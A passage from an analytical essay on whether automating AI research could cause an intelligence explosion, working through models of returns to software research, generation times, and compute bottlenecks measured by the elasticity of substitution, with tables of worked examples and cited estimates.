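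- **Efficiency.** The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text). Less than three years later, a model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04.
- **Computing power.** The amount available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. They base this on the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and on the revenue of AI companies.

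Multiplying the two gives 25-fold growth a year, or an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI research effort would be growing 600 times as fast.

This would make the change feel sudden. If human effort at parity is 1, total effort is 2. At these growth rates, AI would have added only 0.04 one year before parity and less than 0.002 two years before. Total effort would rise by about 8% in the first of those two years, double in the year just before parity, and grow thirteenfold in the year after.

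The tenfold figure is the weaker of the two inputs. A cheap model can match an older one on a test of knowledge without matching it at research. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the figure with a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) roughly halves the cost of running a model. But in a footnote they derive a less favourable rule for language models, in which effective training compute must quadruple to halve the cost. By that rule, the tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute they report would cut costs only about threefold, and research effort would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

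Eightfold growth is still much faster than 4%, so the broad conclusion holds. The estimate also leaves out several things that would raise it, such as using better training to make smarter researchers instead of cheaper ones. More recent figures support the computing input. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold.

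The step from number of copies to research effort is more doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, though they acknowledge room for disagreement. Their later calculation of technological progress allows for duplicated work and for discoveries becoming harder to find. By that calculation, a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, and they project ten-million-fold growth even in their conservative scenario.

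None of this requires Good's loop, since the 25-fold figure extrapolates trends that human researchers and chip purchases have largely driven.

### Hanson's comment and a reply

Hanson's published comment on the chapter, reprinted in a later post titled *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, addresses the third claim, the danger, and doesn't dispute the list of advantages. Hanson argues that human capacities have grown at an accelerating rate, that values have changed faster whenever capacities did, and that people therefore live alongside younger generations who are more powerful and want different things. To argue that it matters little whether these descendants are machines or humans, Hanson quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning about AI with "descendants" substituted for the machines.

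Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until researchers could build AI with stable, desirable goals. Hanson calls people who would do this "value totalitarians", since they would sacrifice growth to control what their descendants value. The plan would work only if every team agreed to use good values, or if the first successful team used them and then stopped all the others. Hanson doubts that this is feasible and distrusts the concentration of power it would require, but concedes that it deserves consideration.

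The post offers a reply on Muehlhauser and Salamon's behalf, though their own would probably look very different. We could also call a computer virus our descendant, but that wouldn't give us a reason to treat it like a child. Someone has to show that AI resembles our children in the ways that matter. The reply's other point is that designers can't avoid choosing an AI's values, so if giving it friendly values is brainwashing, then so is building it in a way that gives it unfriendly ones.

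The second point is hard to rebut, because an AI has no values before somebody trains it. But the reply doesn't refute Hanson's general observation, because faster change would strain relations between old and new even if every machine were friendly.

### Which advantages today's agents have

One clear advantage of language models is that they can be copied. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

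Machines also work in parallel teams. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and some were launching their own subagents. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the heaviest 1% of users at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June, which requires several agents running at once.

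The laboratory in the example had 1,000 workdays of AI labour for each human one, so OpenAI's figure of 3.1 is far lower. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI counts running time and agents write code much faster than people do. An agent that finished a day's programming in an hour would add only an hour to the count. But OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, partly because agents need supervision. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

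Agents can only partly edit their own design. Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined a digital mind that could be altered directly. A language model's abilities lie in billions of numerical weights, which engineers change mainly by training rather than by hand. OpenAI's agents contribute to the next model by writing research code, fixing infrastructure and monitoring training runs. High-level planning is a minimal share of what they write, and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. An agent can rewrite a line of training code in seconds, but it takes experiments to find out whether the change produces a better model.

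## The mathematics of the feedback loop

Good's argument leaves open how much ability each round of self-improvement would add. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as an investment problem. An AI can put effort into improving itself, then use the ability it gains to make the next improvement. Whether there is an explosion depends on the size of the return on that effort.

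To show how much the size matters, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of neutrons that each one leads to in the next round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

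The reactor was that slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast, because each round would have been much shorter. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the length of each round as well as on its return.

Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities for AI:

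- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each small gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so the return on an amount of work is only its logarithm. An AI that invests 1,000 units gets back 6.908, and reinvesting those raises the return to 6.915. Progress all but stops there.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI systems join an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually.
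- **Explosion (k far above 1).** An AI improves its own software so profitably, and so quickly, that it leaves human abilities behind before anyone has built a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky favours the third, mainly because evolution doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each improvement in our ancestors' brains. This is weak evidence about engineering, since a problem's difficulty for natural selection may be very different from its difficulty for a programmer. In technology, exponentially more computing power has given chess programs roughly linear rating gains, while exponentially more research has given chips exponential gains in speed. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law of growth applies, and that researchers should model the causes of progress instead.

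One such model starts from Moore's law, in the form that human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on the latest chips, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the second would take 9 and the third 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this figure, but he does think faster engineers would beat the old trend. The calculation's main fault is that it assumes every doubling takes the same amount of engineering. Chip companies have had to do more and more research to sustain the pace.

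### A model with one unknown

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a model that allows for this growing difficulty. The model covers only software, meaning the algorithms, training methods and other parts of an AI system that can improve without new chips. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let S be the level of the software and R the total research effort that has gone into it so far. The model then needs two assumptions.

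1. Research speed is proportional to S. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. S = R^r. Each time the total effort doubles, the software doubles r times.

The number r is the returns to software research. To double S, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the researchers are also working twice as fast as they were one doubling ago. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

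2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, this factor is 1 and every doubling takes equally long, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, the factor is above 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, the factor is below 1 and each doubling is quicker than the last. The doubling times then form a geometric series with a finite sum, so in this model any r above 1 gives singular growth, with infinitely many doublings in a finite period.

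Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With an r of 1.2, the factor is 0.891, so the doublings take 12 months, 10.7 months, 9.5 months and so on. All of them together take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 110 months. With an r of 0.7, the factor is 1.346, so the first three doublings take 12, 16.2 and 21.7 months. The table adds other values of r, with times in months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | First ten together | All doublings |
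| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 642 | never finish |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 295 | never finish |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 | never finish |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 75 | 110 |
| 1.4 | 12 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 58 | 67 |
| 2.4 | 12 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 35 | 36 |

Eth and Davidson illustrate the same threshold by counting research papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months, and progress is slowing. If it needs only three, they take a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the difficulty grows by less than a factor of two while the workforce doubles.

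An explosion can be far off even when r is above 1. If r is 1.01 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the singularity is 146 years away. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1, because all the times in the table scale with the first doubling, and Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, even an r of 0.7 would make the software about 30 times better in less than a year, before progress tailed off.

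Exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which seems very unlikely to happen by chance. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep r near 1 by putting up barriers when progress feels too fast and removing them when it feels too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### Why r above 1 hasn't already caused an explosion

Even if r is above 1 for human researchers as well, software would not have exploded already, because better software didn't create more human researchers.

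Economists express this with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much the rate of improvement rises when the level of the technology rises by 1%, with human labour and chips held fixed. If it rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. They add the elasticities of two loops. In the first, existing ideas lead to new ones, but this effect is weak when the easy ideas have already been found. In the second, better AI improves research.

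In the model above, the first loop has an elasticity of 1 − 1/r and full automation adds a second loop with an elasticity of 1:

total elasticity = (1 − 1/r) + 1 = 2 − 1/r

With an r of 1.2, the first loop contributes only 0.17, so human research would slow down unless the number of researchers kept growing. Automation raises the total to 1.17, just over the threshold. With an r of 0.7, automation raises the total from −0.43 to 0.57, which is still below the threshold.

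Partial automation would add less than 1. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that elasticities can change, so a technology could accelerate by itself for a while and then stop. They think even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. If S = R^r, the software's growth rate is r times the growth rate of total research effort, so r is the first rate divided by the second. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a median improvement of 28% a year across a wide range of algorithms handling large amounts of data. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which they say should be treated especially cautiously.

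Their better estimates come from analyses by Epoch AI. The most relevant covers image recognition between 2012 and 2022, when the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
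| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

For image recognition, the 5th percentile is 0.8 and the 95th is 2.4. In the earlier table, the process never finishes at 0.8 and finishes in three years at 2.4.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what the data leave out. Laboratories also improve models after the main training, which might double r, and better software brings new abilities as well as lower costs, which might double it again. Their best guess is then roughly 1 to 4. But all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing fast. If it stopped growing, researchers could run fewer experiments and would no longer get the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes possible. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between about 0.5 and 2.

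So the final range includes values above and below 1, and judgment has moved it further than any measurement did. The model also depends on how much research the same chips can do after an improvement, whereas the image recognition figures measure how much compute researchers need to train a system. A laboratory can often use savings in training compute to produce a better AI researcher, but nobody knows how much better for a given saving.

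More recent estimates are a little more favourable to an explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

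The condition that r stays constant is demanding, especially when r is low. In the simple model, the percentage growth rate of the software is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). With an r of 1.2, the exponent is one sixth, so the software must become a million times better before its growth rate rises tenfold. With an r of 1.9, a 130-fold improvement is enough. A jump in speed at the moment of automation would lower both figures. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, since there must be a limit to what anyone can get out of a fixed set of chips. They see no reason to expect that limit to lie just above human level. That is fair, but r could easily drop below 1 during a millionfold improvement.

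The form of the equation is an assumption. Eth and Davidson defend it by pointing to solar panels and transistors, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with every doubling of cumulative production over several decades. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, partly because making more of something isn't the same as researching it, and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more critical. It finds a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but argues that the estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments would do more to settle whether r is above 1.

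### Faster than exponential but never singular

Ord objects to the form of the equation, so his objection would apply even if researchers knew r exactly. In the model above, software improves at a rate proportional to S raised to the power 2 − 1/r. (Ord uses r for this whole exponent, so his r equals the one here only when both are 1.) Economists like power functions because a single exponent can describe slow, exponential or explosive growth, but real progress may not follow a power function.

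Ord therefore lets the rate of improvement be any function f(A) of the AI's capability A. The time it takes to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by f(A). Adding up the steps all the way to infinity gives the total time:

time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from today's level upwards

If this total is finite, growth is singular. The condition for super-exponential growth is weaker, requiring only that the percentage growth rate, f(A) ÷ A, rises above every fixed level. When f(A) is a power of A, either both conditions hold or neither does, so a modeller who uses only powers never sees them differ.

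The percentage growth rate can rise forever without A reaching infinity in a finite time. This happens when f(A) = A × log(A), because the growth rate, log(A), rises too slowly. In equal steps of time, A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, 100 million and 10 quadrillion, with the exponent doubling at every step. This extremely fast growth is called double exponential growth.

Ord describes one way this could happen. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's productivity rises slightly as A grows, in proportion to log(A), because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Their combined productivity is then proportional to A × log(A). The inventor Ray Kurzweil already preferred this form in 2003, reasoning that a finite world can hardly produce infinite knowledge.

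On its own this is a minor result, as Ord admits. The gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow in such equations, since even A^1.001 gives singular growth. A slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would bring growth back down to exponential or slower.

### The time each generation takes

The gap becomes much wider once the model includes how long each round of improvement takes. In the continuous equations used so far, every improvement, however small, speeds up research immediately. In reality, an AI has to develop, train and test a successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

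When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the volume also rises in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. These steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes the growth well. In AI, a step can last months or years. For singular growth, the steps matter however short they are.

If every generation takes at least some fixed time, such as a week, only finitely many generations can fit between now and any future date. Each makes a finite improvement, so capability on that date is finite too, however large the improvements are or how quickly they grow. A rule that would be singular in continuous time, such as adding A² to capability A in every round, gives double exponential growth instead.

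Singular growth therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens if two conditions hold, and only then:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on.
- The improvements add up to infinity, however small each one is. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

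Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy the Zeno condition, because their sum never exceeds 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their sum grows without limit. The Moore's law calculation is singular in this setting too, because its doubling times of 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on add up to 36 months.

Intelligence reaches infinity in finite time only if both conditions hold. Adding the same amount in every generation is enough if the Zeno condition holds, but no improvement is large enough if it fails. This contradicts the usual picture, in which an explosion comes from each AI making a bigger improvement than the last.

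However, the theorem is about what happens at infinity, and can be a poor guide to what people would experience. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. This loop is not singular, but starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two units of time. In the second, the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. This loop is singular, yet after a million generations and more than 13 units of time, A has risen only to about 15. The first loop is far more worrying for anyone concerned about the speed of AI progress. Ord's result makes a literal singularity less likely, but does little to show that progress would be manageable.

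### A minimum generation time in the r = 1.2 case

In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, the first doubling took 12 months, the second 10.7, the third 9.5 and so on, and the number of doublings became infinite after about 110 months. Suppose each doubling requires one new generation of AI, which takes at least three months to produce. The first 12 doublings are unaffected, and the 13th would have taken three months anyway. Every later doubling also takes three months. The table shows the number of doublings completed by the end of each month.

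| Month | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 6 | 6 |
| 86 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 108 | 34 | 20 |
| 110 | infinitely many | 21 |
| 120 | | 24 |

The singularity disappears, and growth becomes exponential after about seven years. But the software still improves 16-fold a year, and by month 110 it is about two million times better than at the start. An observer in month 86 would have seen the same history in both cases.

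The result also depends on how much progress each generation can make. If faster researchers could make more than one doubling's worth of progress in each three-month generation, growth would stay super-exponential. At an r of 1.2, the number of digits in S would eventually rise by about 20% per generation. This is double exponential growth, which again never reaches infinity in finite time.

Ord finds it plausible that each generation would improve on the last by a fixed proportion, which leads to four phases. Human researchers first drive exponential growth. AI then shortens the generations, so the growth rate rises. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but faster, and it finally levels off as capability nears some ceiling. On this account, the explosion is the second phase, when progress goes from human speed to machine speed.

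How far generation times can fall depends on the feedback loop. Ord's examples range from decades for a new way of making chips, to months for a better training method, to seconds for changes to the instructions and tools around an existing model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements without changing the model itself. Eth and Davidson argue that AI could use some of its gains to shorten training runs, and that the need to do so would delay an explosion but not prevent it. They don't expect training times to keep shrinking forever, though.

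Doubling time is easy to confuse with generation time, but the two are different. A loop that doubles capability in a one-second generation has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in a two-second generation. If each generation takes three months and the factor of improvement grows without limit, the doubling time will fall towards zero without leading to a singularity. A falling doubling time is therefore evidence of super-exponential growth but not, on its own, of a singularity.

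### What measurements can show

Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can show that a singularity is coming, because the condition for a singularity covers every level of capability up to infinity. If researchers measured a total elasticity of 1.17 at an AI company, the value for an r of 1.2, the elasticity might still fall below 1 at a level that no AI has reached yet. A company with a measured elasticity of 0.9 couldn't rule out an explosion either, since a later discovery might raise it.

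Forecasting from the data requires assuming a form for the curve, and the r model assumes that r stays constant. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. It would also help to know whether the elasticity has been rising or falling, and how far generation times could shrink.

Near the threshold, even a correct model would be of little use. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten years of growth make the software about 1,280 times better with an r of 1.01 and about 830 times better with an r of 0.99. Measures of AI progress are so rough that it would be very hard to tell the first process, which is heading for infinity, from the second, which is slowing down.

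The choice of scale is a separate problem, as it was with chess ratings. The series 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million grows double exponentially, but counting the zeros gives 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Conversely, someone could use a score that doubles every year as a power of 10 and present the result as super-exponential.

The r model partly avoids this problem because its first assumption fixes the scale of S, which must double when the amount of research that the chips can do doubles. The drawback is that S then measures the supply of research labour rather than intelligence. Ord says that models of this type describe a "labour explosion", and regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. But a large supply of labour doesn't guarantee a wide range of abilities. Even with unlimited computing power,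 today's methods might not produce an AI that excelled at work where there is no clear way to tell good answers from bad.

As noted earlier, singular growth remains singular on a logarithmic scale, but some other changes of scale can create or remove a singularity. Suppose an AI gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. It fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it stops failing, and the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite. This singularity appears when progress is measured by tasks between failures, but not when it is measured by the success rate. The AI has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, and another AI might still do much harder tasks, or do the same ones with less computing power.

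Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, has the same weakness. The time horizon could go to infinity without the AI matching people at skills the tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning on the job.

AI companies have some of the missing information. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Chan and colleagues add that estimating r properly would require knowing how the companies divide their research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers.

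## What could slow or stop the loop

In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked the members of an email list what would limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. At a recent workshop, some people had expected self-improvement to outrun society's ability to adapt, while others thought it would be slow enough for several superintelligent machines to emerge. Sandberg suggested seven possible limits: economic growth, investment, experiments, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and the time signals take to travel at the speed of light.

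Loosemore and Goertzel wrote their essay in reply to this list and concluded that none of the seven was likely to stop AI from going from human level to 1,000 times human level. Their answers on investment and signal speed have held up well. Their answer on experiments looks weaker, because AI experiments now need large numbers of scarce chips. The other main things that could slow the loop today are the time it takes to train a new model and the tasks that AI can't yet do.

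### Investment and economic growth

When Loosemore and Goertzel wrote, few investors were interested in human-level AI. They argued that a working prototype would change this, that governments would fund rival projects on the scale of the Apollo programme, and that the software industry, finance and the military would all pay for useful AI. Investors have since put plenty of money into AI, even though no machine yet meets their standard for a prototype. According to the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues review, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and outside investors have financed most of the AI companies' spending. Better AI can attract more revenue, which buys more chips, so money may form a second feedback loop alongside the one in software.

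But spending can't grow much faster than the economy forever. If it started at 1% of the economy and tripled every year, it would exceed the whole economy within five years. Politics may limit it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Complexity, bandwidth and the speed of light

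Software complexity would limit the loop if even a very capable AI found its own code too hard to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that a machine can connect directly to programming tools in ways a brain can't, and that it could always build faster hardware instead. Faster hardware would not help much if the loop is supposed to run in months, because new chips need factories.

Loosemore and Goertzel's essay also assumes that the AI understands its own design. The futurist Peter Bishop questioned this in a comment printed with the 2012 book version. Bishop wrote that people don't understand the design of their own minds, so they might build an AI that doesn't understand its own either, especially if it were a neural network. Today's leading models are neural networks, and researchers keep improving them without fully understanding them, so self-understanding isn't essential. But a researcher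 who can't work out from the design whether a change will help has to try it, which makes experiments more important.

Bishop also asked how fast an "explosion" has to be, and noted that the only known case of one intelligence creating another, people building AI, would have taken some 50,000 years. That figure is a poor guide to how long the next case would take, because nobody was trying to build AI for nearly all of that time.

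Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* updates the complexity objection. It accepts that models will become central to their own development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It also expects more repetition and waste as laboratories add agents, which is plausible because copies of one model easily duplicate each other's work. Whether this waste would stop an acceleration depends on how quickly it grows.

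Bandwidth, the rate at which machines can exchange information, looks like a less serious limit. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that researchers can divide most problems into parts, so AI systems would rarely have to wait for a free channel. They concede that bandwidth inside a single machine could matter if its working memory needed every part to connect to every other. Even then, the machine could become much faster before bandwidth held it back.

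The speed of light also leaves room for machines much faster than brains. Brain cells signal about once a millisecond, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time. If a machine signalled a thousand times as often, light could still travel 300 metres between signals, enough to cross a large building.

### Experiments and the chips to run them

Some experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, though they suggest that a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a smaller, faster test. Their main argument is that companies complain about the cost and shortage of good scientists, not that experiments take too long. They say it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of scientific talent and experimental speed at the same time.

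An AI company that divides its budget sensibly buys chips until another dollar spent on them adds no more than another dollar spent on staff. Chips and staff are then both scarce, and a sudden abundance of researchers would leave the company short of chips.

Suppose ten researchers each think of one experiment a week, and their chips can run ten experiments a week. If 990 AI researchers join them, the laboratory has 1,000 ideas a week but can still test only ten. If the AI researchers can only propose more experiments of the same size, progress is no faster. If they can pick out the ten best ideas, or test some ideas on smaller models, they partly make up for the shortage of chips. But they also add to the shortage, because they run on the same chips as the experiments.

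Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1, which means that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if σ is below 1. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions.

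A standard formula turns σ into a speed of progress. Let labour L and computing power C both start at 1 and carry equal weight:

speed = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With C fixed at 1, the speed therefore cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, which grows without limit as labour grows. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour multiplies and computing power stays fixed.

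| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the results range only from 1.8 to 3.2, so a laboratory could add many AI researchers without learning whether its ceiling was 6 or 1,000. A σ between 0.83 and 0.91 would fit the 14-fold speedup that Greenblatt and Lifland's guess implied for a thousand times the labour.

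These ceilings limit the speed of progress. An AI can keep improving at the maximum speed, but as ideas become harder to find, each new one will take more experiments and progress will slow.

### What the estimates of σ show

One well-known estimate of σ between labour and equipment in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI argued that with a value like this, a software explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold. Davidson examines the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

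*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate for AI research itself. It uses data on wages, staff, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu looked at how the companies' computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

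Their answer depends on whether researchers need only raw computing power, as in one model, or experiments close in size to the largest current AI models, as in the other. The table gives their main estimates of σ and some of their checks.

| What researchers need | Main estimate | Data since 2020 | DeepMind only | Different measure of chip prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | 1.49 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
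| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.77 | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used far more of them per employee, which makes raw computing power look like a substitute for labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing power, as they would if researchers and large experiments were useful only together. Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, and Whitfill and Wu treat the estimate as roughly zero.

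They show that if σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and by enough that human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. They find this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on the usual question of whether research labour grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the problems.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the top row is below the threshold of 1. In the formula above, that value would cap the speedup at a factor of roughly 300, which is very large but finite.

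The bottom row has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. They assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every company and year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Nobody seems to know the ratio with much confidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one, compared with the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two sources may define research differently.

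Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive. They suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. A simpler option they suggest is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

Even a σ of exactly 1 could prevent an explosion. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of about two thirds in research and labour one third, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%. By the summary's calculation, this cuts the returns to software research to about a third of their previous value, below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. The same cut would lower the previous section's estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

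### Could better experiments make up for scarce chips?

Davidson thinks that estimates from manufacturing overstate how much of an obstacle computing power is. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its average one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher σ, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI might do this in days or weeks.

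Another reply is that experiments are the scarce input, and better algorithms allow more of them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if only near-frontier experiments are useful, because the frontier moves up too. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

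This is strong evidence against a σ of zero. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the leading companies doubled or tripled their staff every year for part of that period, and extra labour can make up for missing experiments for a while even when the two are complements.

Small experiments may also miss the improvements that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In their extreme example, an AI's capability equals its training compute T multiplied by the quality of its algorithms A, but raising A above T adds nothing. If T is 10, better algorithms can raise capability to at most 100 until the laboratory gets more chips. But they point out that researchers may have favoured algorithms suited to large models because chips were becoming more plentiful. With a fixed supply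 of chips, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

Forethought's note gives −0.2 to 0 as the most likely range for ρ, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. This relies heavily on Davidson's judgment that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, because unlimited AI researchers could, for example, design better experiments and stop bad ones early. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. I think this range is reasonable, but the value of ρ isn't based on any measurement of AI research.

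### The time it takes to train a new model

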